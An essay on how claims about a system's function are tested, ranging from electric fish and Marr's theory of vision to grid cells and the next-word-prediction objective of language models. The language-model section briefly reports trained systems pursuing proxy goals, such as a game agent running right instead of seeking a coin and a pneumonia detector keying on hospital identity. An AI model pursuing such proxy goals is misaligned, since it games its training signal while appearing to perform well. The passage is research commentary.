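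Critics conclude that the free energy principle rules out nothing. Friston largely agrees, but doesn't consider this a defect. He compares it to the principle of stationary action in physics. Physicists can use that principle to derive the motion of a ball or a planet once they specify the forces, but they don't test it on its own. On this view, experiments should test particular theories of how the brain reduces free energy, such as predictive coding. In that theory, higher brain areas send predictions to lower ones and receive signals about the errors.

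The free energy principle can fairly be defended as a mathematical framework rather than a model, but this defense limits what anyone can claim on its behalf. A physicist can measure the forces on a ball without watching where it goes. A researcher who explains an animal's movements by its expectations needs a similarly independent way to measure those expectations, or the explanation only redescribes the movements. If recordings showed no sign of error signals in the brain, that would be strong evidence against predictive coding, but defenders of the free energy principle could look for another process that fits the principle.

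## How claims about a system's function are tested

A claim about what a system is for needs independent evidence, just like a claim about what an animal expects. Without it, a functional account can't help anyone test a computational theory, because the theorist can adjust each to fit the other.

The leaky integrator shows how easily a claim about function can become circular. A researcher who thought that the network stored an animal's distance from home could respond to the leak by deciding that the network warns of overexertion instead. The leak would then be both the evidence that the network monitors exertion and the behavior that monitoring exertion is supposed to explain.

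Requiring a functional account before a computational theory can be tested also seems to start a regress, because the functional account is itself a claim about the world that needs testing. The regress would be endless only if every claim needed a functional account, and many don't. An experimenter can find out whether a network's output reaches the leg muscles without any view about the network's purpose. *Theory Before the Test*, a 2021 paper on how psychologists should build theories, recommends starting with a sketch of a capacity's inputs and outputs, and this sketch need not include any assumptions about goals.

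The circularity is therefore the more serious worry. To avoid it, a researcher needs evidence that could count against the functional account even if the claim about the mapping is correct. For the supposed exertion monitor, one could block the network's output and see whether animals run themselves to exhaustion. The recordings of the leak do not show whether they would.

### The animal and its surroundings

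One possible source of such evidence is the animal's environment. The psychologist William Warren gives two examples, one much stronger than the other, in *Information Is Where You Find It* (2021).

The first is the narwhal's tusk, a tooth two to three meters long. For 500 years people have suggested that it is a weapon, a rudder, an ice pick or an ornament. Warren favors the newer idea that it is a sense organ. Tiny channels connect its nerves to the seawater, and water under forming ice becomes saltier, so a narwhal could use its tusk to sense that it is about to come up under ice it can't break through. When experimenters ran salty and fresh water in turn over the tusks of six males, the salty water raised the animals' heart rates by 15 percent. This is good evidence that the tusk can detect salt, but weaker evidence that detecting salt is its function. Most females have no tusk, though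 they also need to surface to breathe.

Warren's other example is an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, that surrounds itself with a weak electric field. Nearby objects distort the field and cast an electrical "shadow" on the fish's skin. Living things distort it distinctively because they have capacitance, the ability to store charge, so the insect larvae that the fish eats stand out from rocks and dead wood. Related species can detect different ranges of capacitance, each matching the range found in that species' habitat. Anyone can measure the habitat's range without studying the fish, so nobody could have chosen these figures to suit the theory. If every species had been sensitive to the same range regardless of habitat, the claim that this sense is for finding living things would have been harder to defend.

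The same fish judges distance by comparing the blur at a shadow's edge with the shadow's peak. This ratio works for objects of most sizes, shapes and materials, but it should make a perfect metal sphere seem farther away than it is. In experiments, fish treated a metal sphere 3 centimeters away like a cube at 4.5 centimeters, as the theory predicts. The error confirms that the fish use this ratio, which is good enough for them because metal spheres are scarce in rivers.

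### What vision is for

The purpose of human vision is harder to identify. The psychologist James Gibson, like Marr, thought that a theory of vision should begin with the environment. Marr wrote that Gibson had perhaps come closer than anyone else to a computational theory of perception. But they disagreed about the goal of vision. Marr thought that vision produces a description of the shapes and positions of things, which the rest of the mind can use for any purpose. He was impressed by Elizabeth Warrington's patients with damage to the left parietal lobe, who could perceive an object's shape without knowing its name or use. Gibson thought that vision guides action. In his view, animals perceive "affordances", which are opportunities for action in their surroundings, such as ground they can walk on or a gap they can pass through.

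Warren argued in *Does This Computational Theory Solve the Right Problem?* (2012) that Marr had chosen the wrong goal for vision. If vision aimed to recover the exact geometry of a scene, people should be good at judging depths and angles. They often misjudge these, but they reliably see qualitative features of a surface, such as its hills, valleys and ridges. This counts against the most demanding version of Marr's goal. A defender could instead claim that vision aims at a rough description, which is a reasonable correction as long as someone specifies how rough.

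The two views make different predictions about how a baseball player catches a high ball. On the description view, the player would naturally work out the ball's flight, predict where it will land and run there. On the action view, the player may never need to know the landing place. Suppose that the ball starts with an upward speed v, moves toward the player at a steady speed u, and meets no air resistance. It lands after T = 2v/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), and its horizontal distance from the landing place is u(T − t). For a player who is standing at the landing place, the ball's angle α above the horizon therefore obeys

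tan α = ½gt(T − t) / u(T − t) = gt/2u,

which grows at a steady rate. If the player is b meters too far back, the distance is u(T − t) + b, and the growth slows down. If the player is too far forward, it speeds up. With v = 20, u = 15 and g rounded to 10, the values of tan α are:

| Time | At the landing place | 10 m too far back | 10 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
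| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 seconds | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

A fielder might catch a fly ball by predicting where it will land or by continually adjusting to how it appears to move. On the second account, a player who moves forward when the ball's apparent rise slows and backward when it speeds up will end up in the right place. Both accounts imply a catch and a similar path for ordinary balls, so Warren and his colleagues had volunteers chase computer-generated balls in virtual reality, where the researchers could change a ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players kept adjusting to what they saw, and Brown University (2010) announced the researchers' conclusion that prediction has little to do with catching a fly ball.

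This is strong evidence about how people catch balls, but it doesn't establish what vision as a whole is for. Marr himself described houseflies as steering by a rule that needs no picture of the scene, so he could have accepted that people use a few such rules too.

Experiments on gaps leave more room for both views. Warren and Suzanne Whang found that both large and small people begin to turn their shoulders when a gap is narrower than 1.3 times their shoulder width. People who only looked at a gap and judged whether they could walk straight through it put the limit at 1.16. To make this judgment, they could compare the gap with the height of their own eyes. If the gap has width G, the eyes are at height E, half the gap spans an angle β, and the base of the gap lies at an angle α below the horizon, then

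G/E = 2 tan β / tan α.

The limit of 1.16 shoulder widths is about 0.29 eye heights. For someone whose eyes are 160 centimeters above the ground, that is about 46 centimeters. If an experimenter secretly raises the floor around the gap by 20 centimeters, the angle α shrinks as if the eyes were only 140 centimeters up, and the limit should fall to about 41 centimeters. Warren and Whang tried this with a false floor, and people accepted narrower gaps, at almost exactly the predicted ratio.

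Warren takes the result as support for Gibson, because people seem to see the gap in terms of their own bodies. But a supporter of Marr could say that people use eye height to estimate the width of anything and then compare the estimate with their shoulders, which would lead to the same error. A better test of purpose would ask people who can't see the false floor whether a table would fit through the gap. They should misjudge the table too if vision produces a general description of the scene, but not necessarily if it only guides walking.

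Gibson's view also has trouble with things an animal can't currently see. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* (2016) accepts that some actions need no three-dimensional model but points out that animals retrieve objects that are out of view, so they must represent them somehow. Work on Gibson's side has also moved closer to Marr's position. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* (2022) gives Gibson's theory a mathematical form and argues that the light reaching a moving eye contains enough information to pick out objects and follow them over time. Recognizing lasting objects is close to the task Marr assigned to vision.

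Research on the brain suggests that the original question was too simple, because vision seems both to describe the scene and to guide action. Shagrir and Bechtel describe how neuroscientists found two main pathways beyond the first visual area of the cortex. In 1983 Mishkin, Ungerleider and Macko proposed that one pathway identifies objects and the other locates them. In 1995 Milner and Goodale argued that the second pathway guides action. They had studied a patient, D.F., who couldn't report the angle of a slot but could turn a card to the correct angle and post it through. If vision only described the scene, anyone who could use the angle to post a card should also be able to report it. The two pathways exchange information at several points, however, so they don't correspond neatly to Marr's and Gibson's accounts.

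Shagrir and Bechtel conclude that scientists discover a system's task through research and often revise it while studying the mechanism. They criticize Marr for relying too much on general knowledge about the world. In one of their examples from outside vision, scientists spent about a century trying to explain how animals produce heat. That project ended around 1930, when they realized that the heat was real but was a waste product that animals can't use to do work. Animals store usable energy in a molecule called ATP, so researchers turned to explaining how the body makes it.

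Revising a task in this way differs from choosing a new one to rescue a theory, because the new task has implications for other cases. Milner and Goodale's proposal implies that some patients should have the opposite of D.F.'s problem. Neurologists knew of such patients, who have optic ataxia and can describe an object but reach for it clumsily.

### Taking apart a known machine

Researchers can also test a claim about function by interfering with a system or recording its activity. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood completely. It powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 switching transistors and all their connections, which provided the basis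 for the simulation used in the study. Jonas and Kording chose three games as the chip's "behaviors": *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip only started each game and ran it for ten seconds.

They first imitated a standard method in neuroscience, which is to damage one part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the first frame:

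| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that matter to only one game belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. They matter only to that game because of the instructions it happens to run while starting up, so it would be careless to conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

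Brown (2014) had made the same point with a story in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and finds that those with no picture all have damaged video cards. The neuropsychologist knows that the card is necessary but not how the computer works.

Other methods gave Jonas and Kording results that looked like findings about brains:

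- An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched on more often when the latest point on the screen had a particular brightness, much as cells in the visual system respond to light. None of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves, which were byproducts of the computation.
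- A statistical test for whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's correctly found that the registers, which store numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. For *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method for summarizing the activity of all the transistors at once picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

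The last result was correct, but Jonas and Kording recognized the signals because they already knew the chip had them. None of the methods revealed the chip's basic cycle of fetching an instruction, decoding it and carrying it out.

Neuroscientists disagreed about how far this applies to their own work. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some thought the study attacked a straw man or stretched the analogy too far. Jonas and Kording concede that neurons are noisy and far more varied than transistors, that brains can often work around damage, and that a large part of a mammal's brain is much more specialized than any part of this chip. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether we can summarize the brain as a hierarchy of modules, as engineers do with a processor.

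The choice of behaviors seems to me the most important difference, and it also makes the study relevant to the circle. A general-purpose processor's function is to carry out whatever instructions it receives, and running a game is one of its many uses. The experiment treated the games as the chip's behaviors, which built in a mistaken account of its function that disabling transistors could not correct. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that the results would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

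"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" notes that the researchers could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. A one-bit adder takes two binary digits and a carried digit, so it has eight possible inputs. An experimenter who could control those inputs would need only eight trials to check a suspected adder.

Damage is much more informative when a behavior depends mainly on one operation. In 1987 Stephen Cannon and David Robinson reported damaging the brainstem network that holds monkeys' eyes still. The monkeys could still move their eyes quickly to a target, but the eyes then drifted back toward the center within a fraction of a second. This fits the claim that the network stores eye position and is hard to reconcile with the claim that it launches the movements. Although the experimenters had a function in mind when they chose what to damage,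 that choice didn't determine the result.

### Whether to begin with the computational level

The microprocessor study might suggest that researchers should follow Marr and begin with a theory of the task. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, argues that this has worked only for relatively easy problems. One is finding the direction of a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. If the ears are a distance d apart and sound travels at speed c, the difference is roughly

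Δt = (d/c) sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the sound and straight ahead. For ears 20 centimeters apart and a sound 30 degrees to one side, it is about 0.3 milliseconds. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that nerve fibers of different lengths delay the signals from each ear, so that each direction makes a different cell receive both signals at once. Forty years later, Carr and Konishi reported such delay lines in the barn owl.

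Here an account of the task led to a prediction about anatomy that nobody could check at the time, which is the kind of evidence that avoids circular reasoning. Other animals may use a different method. Recordings from small mammals such as gerbils have fitted Jeffress's scheme less well, although these animals also use the time difference to locate sounds.

Pillow doubts that anyone can even write down a useful computational theory for a hard problem such as recognizing objects. He considers zero-crossings and other features of Marr's theory of vision to be dead ends for computer vision, because systems that learn from large collections of images have overtaken them. He also lists discoveries that came from recordings and that no analysis of the task had predicted. One is the grid cell, a neuron in the brain's navigation system that fires whenever an animal reaches one of the places that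 form a regular triangular pattern.

Lengyel's companion article, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* (2024), defends the levels. The exchange grew out of a debate at a symposium on Marr in September 2019. Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe Lengyel's position as pluralistic and building on Marr's original insight. A pluralist can accept much of what Pillow says about where discoveries come from. Researchers can find a cell first and ask about its purpose later, and the levels still help keep the questions apart.

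Pillow has the better argument about the order of work, since researchers found grid cells without a theory that predicted them. But the recordings that revealed the cells' triangular pattern did not show what the pattern is for. Researchers have tried to find out by training artificial networks on a task and checking whether the pattern appears.

### Upside-down faces

Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs explain the reasoning behind this method in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (2023). Although we can't rerun evolution with a different goal, we can train similar networks on different tasks. If a feature of human perception appears only in networks trained on a certain task, it is probably a consequence of being good at that task.

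Their main examples include face recognition. Turning a picture upside down makes most things harder to recognize, but Robert Yin reported in 1969 that it harms people's memory for faces more than their memory for other objects, such as houses and airplanes. Psychologists have often taken this as a sign that the brain handles faces in a special way. Dobs and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition*, tested whether it could result simply from learning to tell people apart:

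| What the network learned to do | Effect of turning pictures upside down |
|---|---|
| Identify individual people | A disproportionate drop for faces, as in humans |
| Name kinds of objects | No such effect for faces |
| Name kinds of objects and detect faces | No such effect for faces |
| Identify people from upside-down pictures | The reverse effect, with upright faces harder |
| Tell types of car apart | A drop for cars |

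The third network is the most important control. Dobs and colleagues gave it as much exposure to faces as the first, but trained it only to detect whether a face was present. Exposure to many faces is therefore not enough to produce the effect. The last two networks show that the effect doesn't require anything specific to faces either. It depends on what a network has learned to tell apart and the orientation in which it learned to do so.

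This evidence avoids the circularity quite well, because nobody trained the networks to do badly with upside-down faces. The effect could easily have appeared in none of the networks, or in all of them. Detecting faces and identifying people sound like similar functions, but the comparison favors the second as the explanation of this effect.

The inference from networks to the brain is less secure. In *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects of expertise support domain-general mechanisms* (2023), Yovel, Grosbard and Abudarham found a similar inversion effect for individual birds, but only in a network that specialized in birds. This agrees with the result for cars, but the same behavior can also bear on whether one mechanism handles everything a person is expert in or each subject has its own. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argue in *Deep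 Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that networks often get human-like results by other means, for example by relying on texture where people rely on shape. A network can therefore show that a task is enough to produce an effect without showing that the human effect came about in the same way.

### Grid cells and the choices of the designer

Research on grid cells shows what can happen when the designer makes more of the choices. Many researchers think grid cells are for path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. From 2018, several groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed units that fire in grid-like patterns, so the task seemed to explain the cells.

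In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 such networks with different designs. Nearly 90 percent learned the task, but only about 10 percent of those developed even one unit with a grid-like pattern. Networks that had to report their position as a pair of coordinates learned to do so without grids. The pattern depended on having the network report its position by reproducing the activity of simulated place cells. A real place cell fires when the animal is in one spot. The simulated cells that led to grids also had a ring of reduced activity, of a suitable width, around that spot.

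A little mathematics shows why the ring matters. Any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves, like the ones in Marr's Fourier transform. If a simulated cell's activity is a bell curve of width σ₁ minus a broader one of width σ₂, both with the same total volume, the strength of the waves with spatial frequency k is proportional to

e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2).

Without the second term, the strength is greatest at k = 0, so no particular spacing stands out. With it, the strength is greatest when

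k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

If σ₂ is twice σ₁, this gives k ≈ 0.96/σ₁. Three waves of that frequency, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a triangular grid whose peaks are about 7.5σ₁ apart. A designer who sets σ₁ to 12 centimeters will get a spacing of about 90 centimeters. Because the designer's choice of σ₁ determines the spacing, the spacing can't count as a prediction of the task. Real animals have several groups of grid cells, each with its own spacing, and these networks did not reproduce them.

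Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed a theory of this kind, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that grid cells appear reliably under the conditions their theory specifies, including a rule that units can't have negative activity, and don't appear when it predicts they won't. On this view, the 11,000 networks confirm the theory, because most of them didn't meet its conditions. This answers the charge that the original results were accidents, but it also concedes the point that matters for function, because a theory that needs place cells with a certain shape doesn't derive grid cells from path integration alone.

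Later work tried other objectives. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues dropped the simulated place cells and trained networks to give each place the same code regardless of the route taken there, and to give different places clearly different codes. The networks developed several groups of grid-like units with different spacings. In *On Conformal Isometry of Grid Cells* (2025), Xu and colleagues instead required equal distances on the floor to correspond to equal changes in the cells' activity. They found that this also leads to triangular grids, and they suggest that it would help an animal plan straight routes.

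These results improve on the earlier ones because the designers no longer specify the shape of the output cells. But they also mean that more than one purpose can lead to the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't identify the purpose. The face experiments avoided part of this problem by changing the task while keeping the networks similar. The survey of 11,000 networks kept the task the same and changed the design. A convincing case would need both comparisons to show whether the task matters and whether anything else does.

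Testing the claim that grid cells support path integration, which means tracking position from one's own movements, also requires evidence from animals. Gil and colleagues (2018), in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, removed a receptor from cells in the brain area that contains grid cells. The grid patterns broke down, while other cells in the area that respond to the animal's location or direction seemed unaffected, and the mice became worse at path integration. If their path integration had not declined, the claim would have been seriously weakened, however many artificial networks had developed grids. The experiment doesn't exclude a role in planning routes. Testing that would require giving such mice landmarks, so that they always know where they are, and seeing whether they can still take a shortcut they have never used.

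## Predicting language models from what they were trained to do

In the studies of faces and grid cells, researchers set each network's task, so they didn't have to infer it from behavior. Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write down the training objective before training starts.

For most of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. (More exactly, it predicts the next token, which can be a word or part of one.) It gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. After "I wrote a", for example, "letter" should get a high probability and "waffle" a low one. Training adjusts the network to reduce

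L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where wᵢ is the word that actually appears in position i and N is the number of words. A word that had a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that had a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

Nobody has a formula for the brain that corresponds to a language model's training objective. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that this objective is a good place to start because it is one of the few things about these models that people understand well. Like Anderson in his rational analysis, they work out what behavior to expect from a system that developed to solve a certain problem, then test whether the model behaves that way. The objective provides the task and the measure of success, and the training text provides the environment. Both exist before anyone has seen how the finished model behaves,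 so researchers can't choose them to fit the results.

### The objective and the learned goal

The objective is only part of a functional account, because a network can do well at a task without pursuing the goal its designers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two examples. In one, a program earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. This mistake shows only if someone moves the coin. In the other, a network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognize which hospital had taken them. Both systems performed well in training.

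The reason training produced a behavior can therefore differ from the goal behind it. On a theory like Millikan's, running to the right has the function of getting the coin, because that is why training preserved the habit. But the coin doesn't guide the program's movements. Similarly, next-word prediction can explain how a language model acquired its habits even if predicting text isn't one of the model's goals.

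Developers also change the task partway through. After the long phase of text prediction, they usually train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores their answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. These stages can matter a great deal even if they are short. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines whether models act on their own moral judgment when a situation pressures them not to. It found that when models started from the same pretrained network, their later training determined whether they had a gap between judgment and action. Next-word prediction can't explain that difference, because the models shared all their training in it.

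### Decoding a cipher

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed demonstration of the approach in *Embers of Autoregression*. They looked for effects of autoregression, which means predicting each word from the ones before it, in tasks where the probability of the text should make no difference.

One such task is a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq". Moving each letter back 13 places decodes the message, and this works equally well whether or not the message makes sense.

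A text predictor, however, faces the problem of finding the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first term measures how well a proposed answer matches the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter, but a network's estimates are rarely perfect. Suppose the coded message contains "punagrq", and the model's first term is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", which differs by one letter. If the rest of the sentence is about people's names and security, "changed" might be 50 times as probable as "chanted". The scores are then 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 × 50, or 2.5, for "changed", so the model gives the wrong answer.

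GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, made this mistake. McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level, where we can work out what mistakes to expect from a system that solves this problem imperfectly. They don't claim that GPT-4 performs the calculation above.

They predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text and when the task itself is common on the internet. To test the first prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a very improbable set by shuffling the words of the altered sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the original sentences from rot-13 but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones. Given the words in reverse order, it restored 97 percent of the original sentences and 53 percent of the shuffled ones.

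Counting showed the same pattern. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters correctly 97 percent of the time, but lists of 29 only 17 percent. The number 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text.

For some tests, McCoy and colleagues changed one word of a sentence so that it remained grammatical but became odd, as when "own" became "owl". Both GPT-4 and its smaller predecessor, GPT-3.5, produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which is rare, GPT-4's answers had little to do with the coded message and were often famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the beginning of Hamlet's best-known soliloquy. The formula predicts this too, because a model that can barely decode the cipher must rely mostly on how common each answer is.

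The second prediction concerned the task. These are GPT-4's scores on pairs of tasks that seem about equally hard:

| Common version | Score | Rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

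The common calculation in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no special use.

### Ruling out other explanations

Several controls make other explanations for these differences less likely. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so McCoy and colleagues checked whether the models knew how words are spelled. Both scored above 99 percent when asked to spell 1,000 words. Because large numbers might be harder to count to than small ones, they also compared common numbers with their immediate neighbors, which kept the average size the same. The models still did much better on the common numbers.

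Sorting provided another check on the account. In a large public collection of web pages, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Descending numerical order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, so the account predicts little difference in accuracy between them. GPT-4 scored 80 percent on descending order and 82 percent on ascending order. If these scores had differed widely, a general difficulty with reversing a list might have explained the result for words.

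The results would have counted strongly against the account if GPT-4 had failed as often on ordinary sentences as on shuffled ones, or if its errors had been random strings of letters. The same is true if its accuracy had fallen steadily as the shift grew, as one would expect if it counted through the alphabet and sometimes made mistakes. Instead, it scored 82 percent on a shift of 1, 2 percent on a shift of 2 and 76 percent on a shift of 3, which is well known because Julius Caesar used it.

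The account was also partly protected from refutation. In the collection of web pages, rot-13 is by far the most common shift, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's training text might contain a different mix of documents. This auxiliary assumption is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't published the training text. Only the company knows the model's environment, which weakens the claim that part of a functional account is available without further investigation.

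McCoy and colleagues published a later version of the study in *PNAS* in 2024, adding Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. More probable answers led to significantly higher accuracy in every combination of model and task except two. Gemini decoded no ciphers at all, so its score couldn't vary, and Claude formed acronyms about equally well whether the result was a common or a rare word. Claude also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, although it still did especially well with rot-13.

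The account also passed a less obvious test. McCoy and colleagues predicted that the question's probability would usually matter less than the answer's, except where the model can't work out the answer and must have seen it before. The question's probability made little difference on most tasks, but it made a large difference when the models had to give the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name.

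This is good evidence that training on text shaped the models' mistakes, but weaker evidence for next-word prediction in particular. McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models text would likely favor probable answers, and that any system that learns from statistics would probably do better at common tasks. To test the role of next-word prediction, someone could train similar networks on the same text with a different objective, as the face researchers did with different tasks.

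### Models that reason before answering

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. This provided a new test, because OpenAI had added an objective that rewards correct reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models, but that its accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47 percent on the least probable sentences to 92 percent on the most probable.

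With o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, perhaps because o1 got nearly everything right. It joined first letters correctly every time and second letters 99.9 percent of the time. But o1 generated far more text while reasoning about the second letters, according to OpenAI's reported counts. Psychologists use reaction times in a similar way when people make too few errors to compare. McCoy and colleagues also made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*, and o1 was then substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

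They regard both the improvement and the remaining errors as support for their approach, since o1 was trained for reasoning and, probably, for text prediction. That seems right, but a researcher who explains successes by one objective and failures by the other could explain almost any score, unless they specify in advance how much each stage of training should matter. The prediction that improbable answers should be harder avoids this problem because it would have failed if o1's errors had been unrelated to probability.

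Studies from 2025 suggest how probability might still interfere with reasoning. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), models had to decode ciphers whose answers were random strings of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found the correct answers but often questioned them because they made no sense in English. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, questioned its answers so often that it reached its length limit before settling on one. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that o1 might favor lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers, but they couldn't check because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning.

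*CipherBank* (2025) suggests that models with later training in reasoning make much better use of a stated rule. When researchers told the models which type of cipher had been used, R1's score rose by about 32 points and that of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, rose by 14. Scores for ordinary chat models from Anthropic and Google rose by only 5 and 2 points. The study didn't test whether probable answers were easier.

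All these scores are now out of date. The best models of late 2026 solve far harder problems, and any model that can run code can easily decode a shift cipher. Accuracy can't depend on probability if it is always 100 percent, so a fair test of current models would have to forbid running code and use harder examples, or measure how much reasoning each answer takes. If a model still made many mistakes and they were unrelated to probability, that would be good evidence that the influence of text prediction had faded.

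### Which standard to judge a model by

Ku and colleagues also recommend comparing models with ideal rules, such as those of probability theory. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6, wind 0.5 and both together 0.4, it should give 0.7 to at least one of them happening. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke probability rules like this one, in much the same way as people's do.

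Whether this is a failure depends on what we think the model is for. A model used for advice should follow the rules of probability. But the model was trained to predict text written mostly by people, who make these mistakes, so a perfect predictor of that text should sometimes reproduce them.

Ku and colleagues add that a wrong answer may be due to the wording of a question rather than a lack of ability. In a task about choosing between gambles, language models nearly always chose the option with the highest expected value if they reasoned in writing first, but their choices were much less consistent if they didn't. This is a fair point, but a researcher could use it to defend a claim about a model's abilities against any bad result. To prevent this, they should say beforehand which wording or method would reveal the ability.

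### Word probabilities and human reading

The quantity that training reduces, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, also appears in a theory of how people read. Surprisal Theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that a word is harder to process the less expected it is. In its usual form, the difficulty of a word w in a context c is proportional to its surprisal,

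−log p(w | c).

Many researchers now compare these probabilities from language models with the time people spend on each word. They often describe the result as a computational-level theory of reading. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object to this in *surprisal is Not a Theory*.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues examined three language models of similar size. GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next word, while RoBERTa learned to fill in gaps using the words on both sides. The researchers compared the models' predictions with people's guesses about how some 3,000 sentences would end. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92, while the best correlation between any model and people was only 0.45. But the provisional guesses in the models' intermediate layers differed greatly. Pythia's early guesses were mostly strings of symbols, for example, whereas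 many of GPT-2's were already common words. The researchers conclude that the models shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

By itself, this finding isn't a problem for a computational-level theory. Marr counted a lens and a digital computer as performing the same Fourier transform, though they have less in common than GPT-2 and Pythia do. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept that many procedures can carry out the same computation. They argue more persuasively that a theory at this level should help us understand the mapping and explain why it suits the task, and that a list of probabilities from a network nobody understands does neither.

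They also criticize how researchers choose a model. Some studies try dozens or hundreds of language models and favor the one that best fits people's reading times. Larger models predict text better but can fit reading times worse, so some researchers have proposed limiting the models' memory. If researchers can change the source of the probabilities until it fits, a good fit provides little support for the theory.

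An error in the Natural Stories Corpus, which more than 120 papers have cited, makes this worry more concrete. In May 2025 its creators announced that the reading times in the original release were misaligned with the text by one word, so researchers had matched each word with the time for its neighbor. Surprisal had still seemed to predict the reading times well. A difficult word often slows people down on the next word too, so a one-word shift need not destroy the relationship. Even so, a test isn't very severe if a theory can pass it when the reading times are matched to the wrong words.

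The case for the other side is that surprisal doesn't need a particular account of what happens in the reader's mind. Richard Futrell and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is an advantage, and the reason is mathematical. Suppose that a reader gives a probability p(T) to each possible structure T of the whole sentence. The next word, w, rules out some structures, and the probability of every remaining one is divided by p(w). The standard measure of how far the reader's beliefs have moved is then

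Σ p(T | w) ln [p(T | w)/p(T)] = ln [1/p(w)] = −ln p(w).

If the remaining structures had a total probability of 10 percent, each becomes ten times as probable and the change is ln 10, or about 2.3. The result is the same whether T stands for a grammatical tree, a meaning or a pattern of activity in a network.

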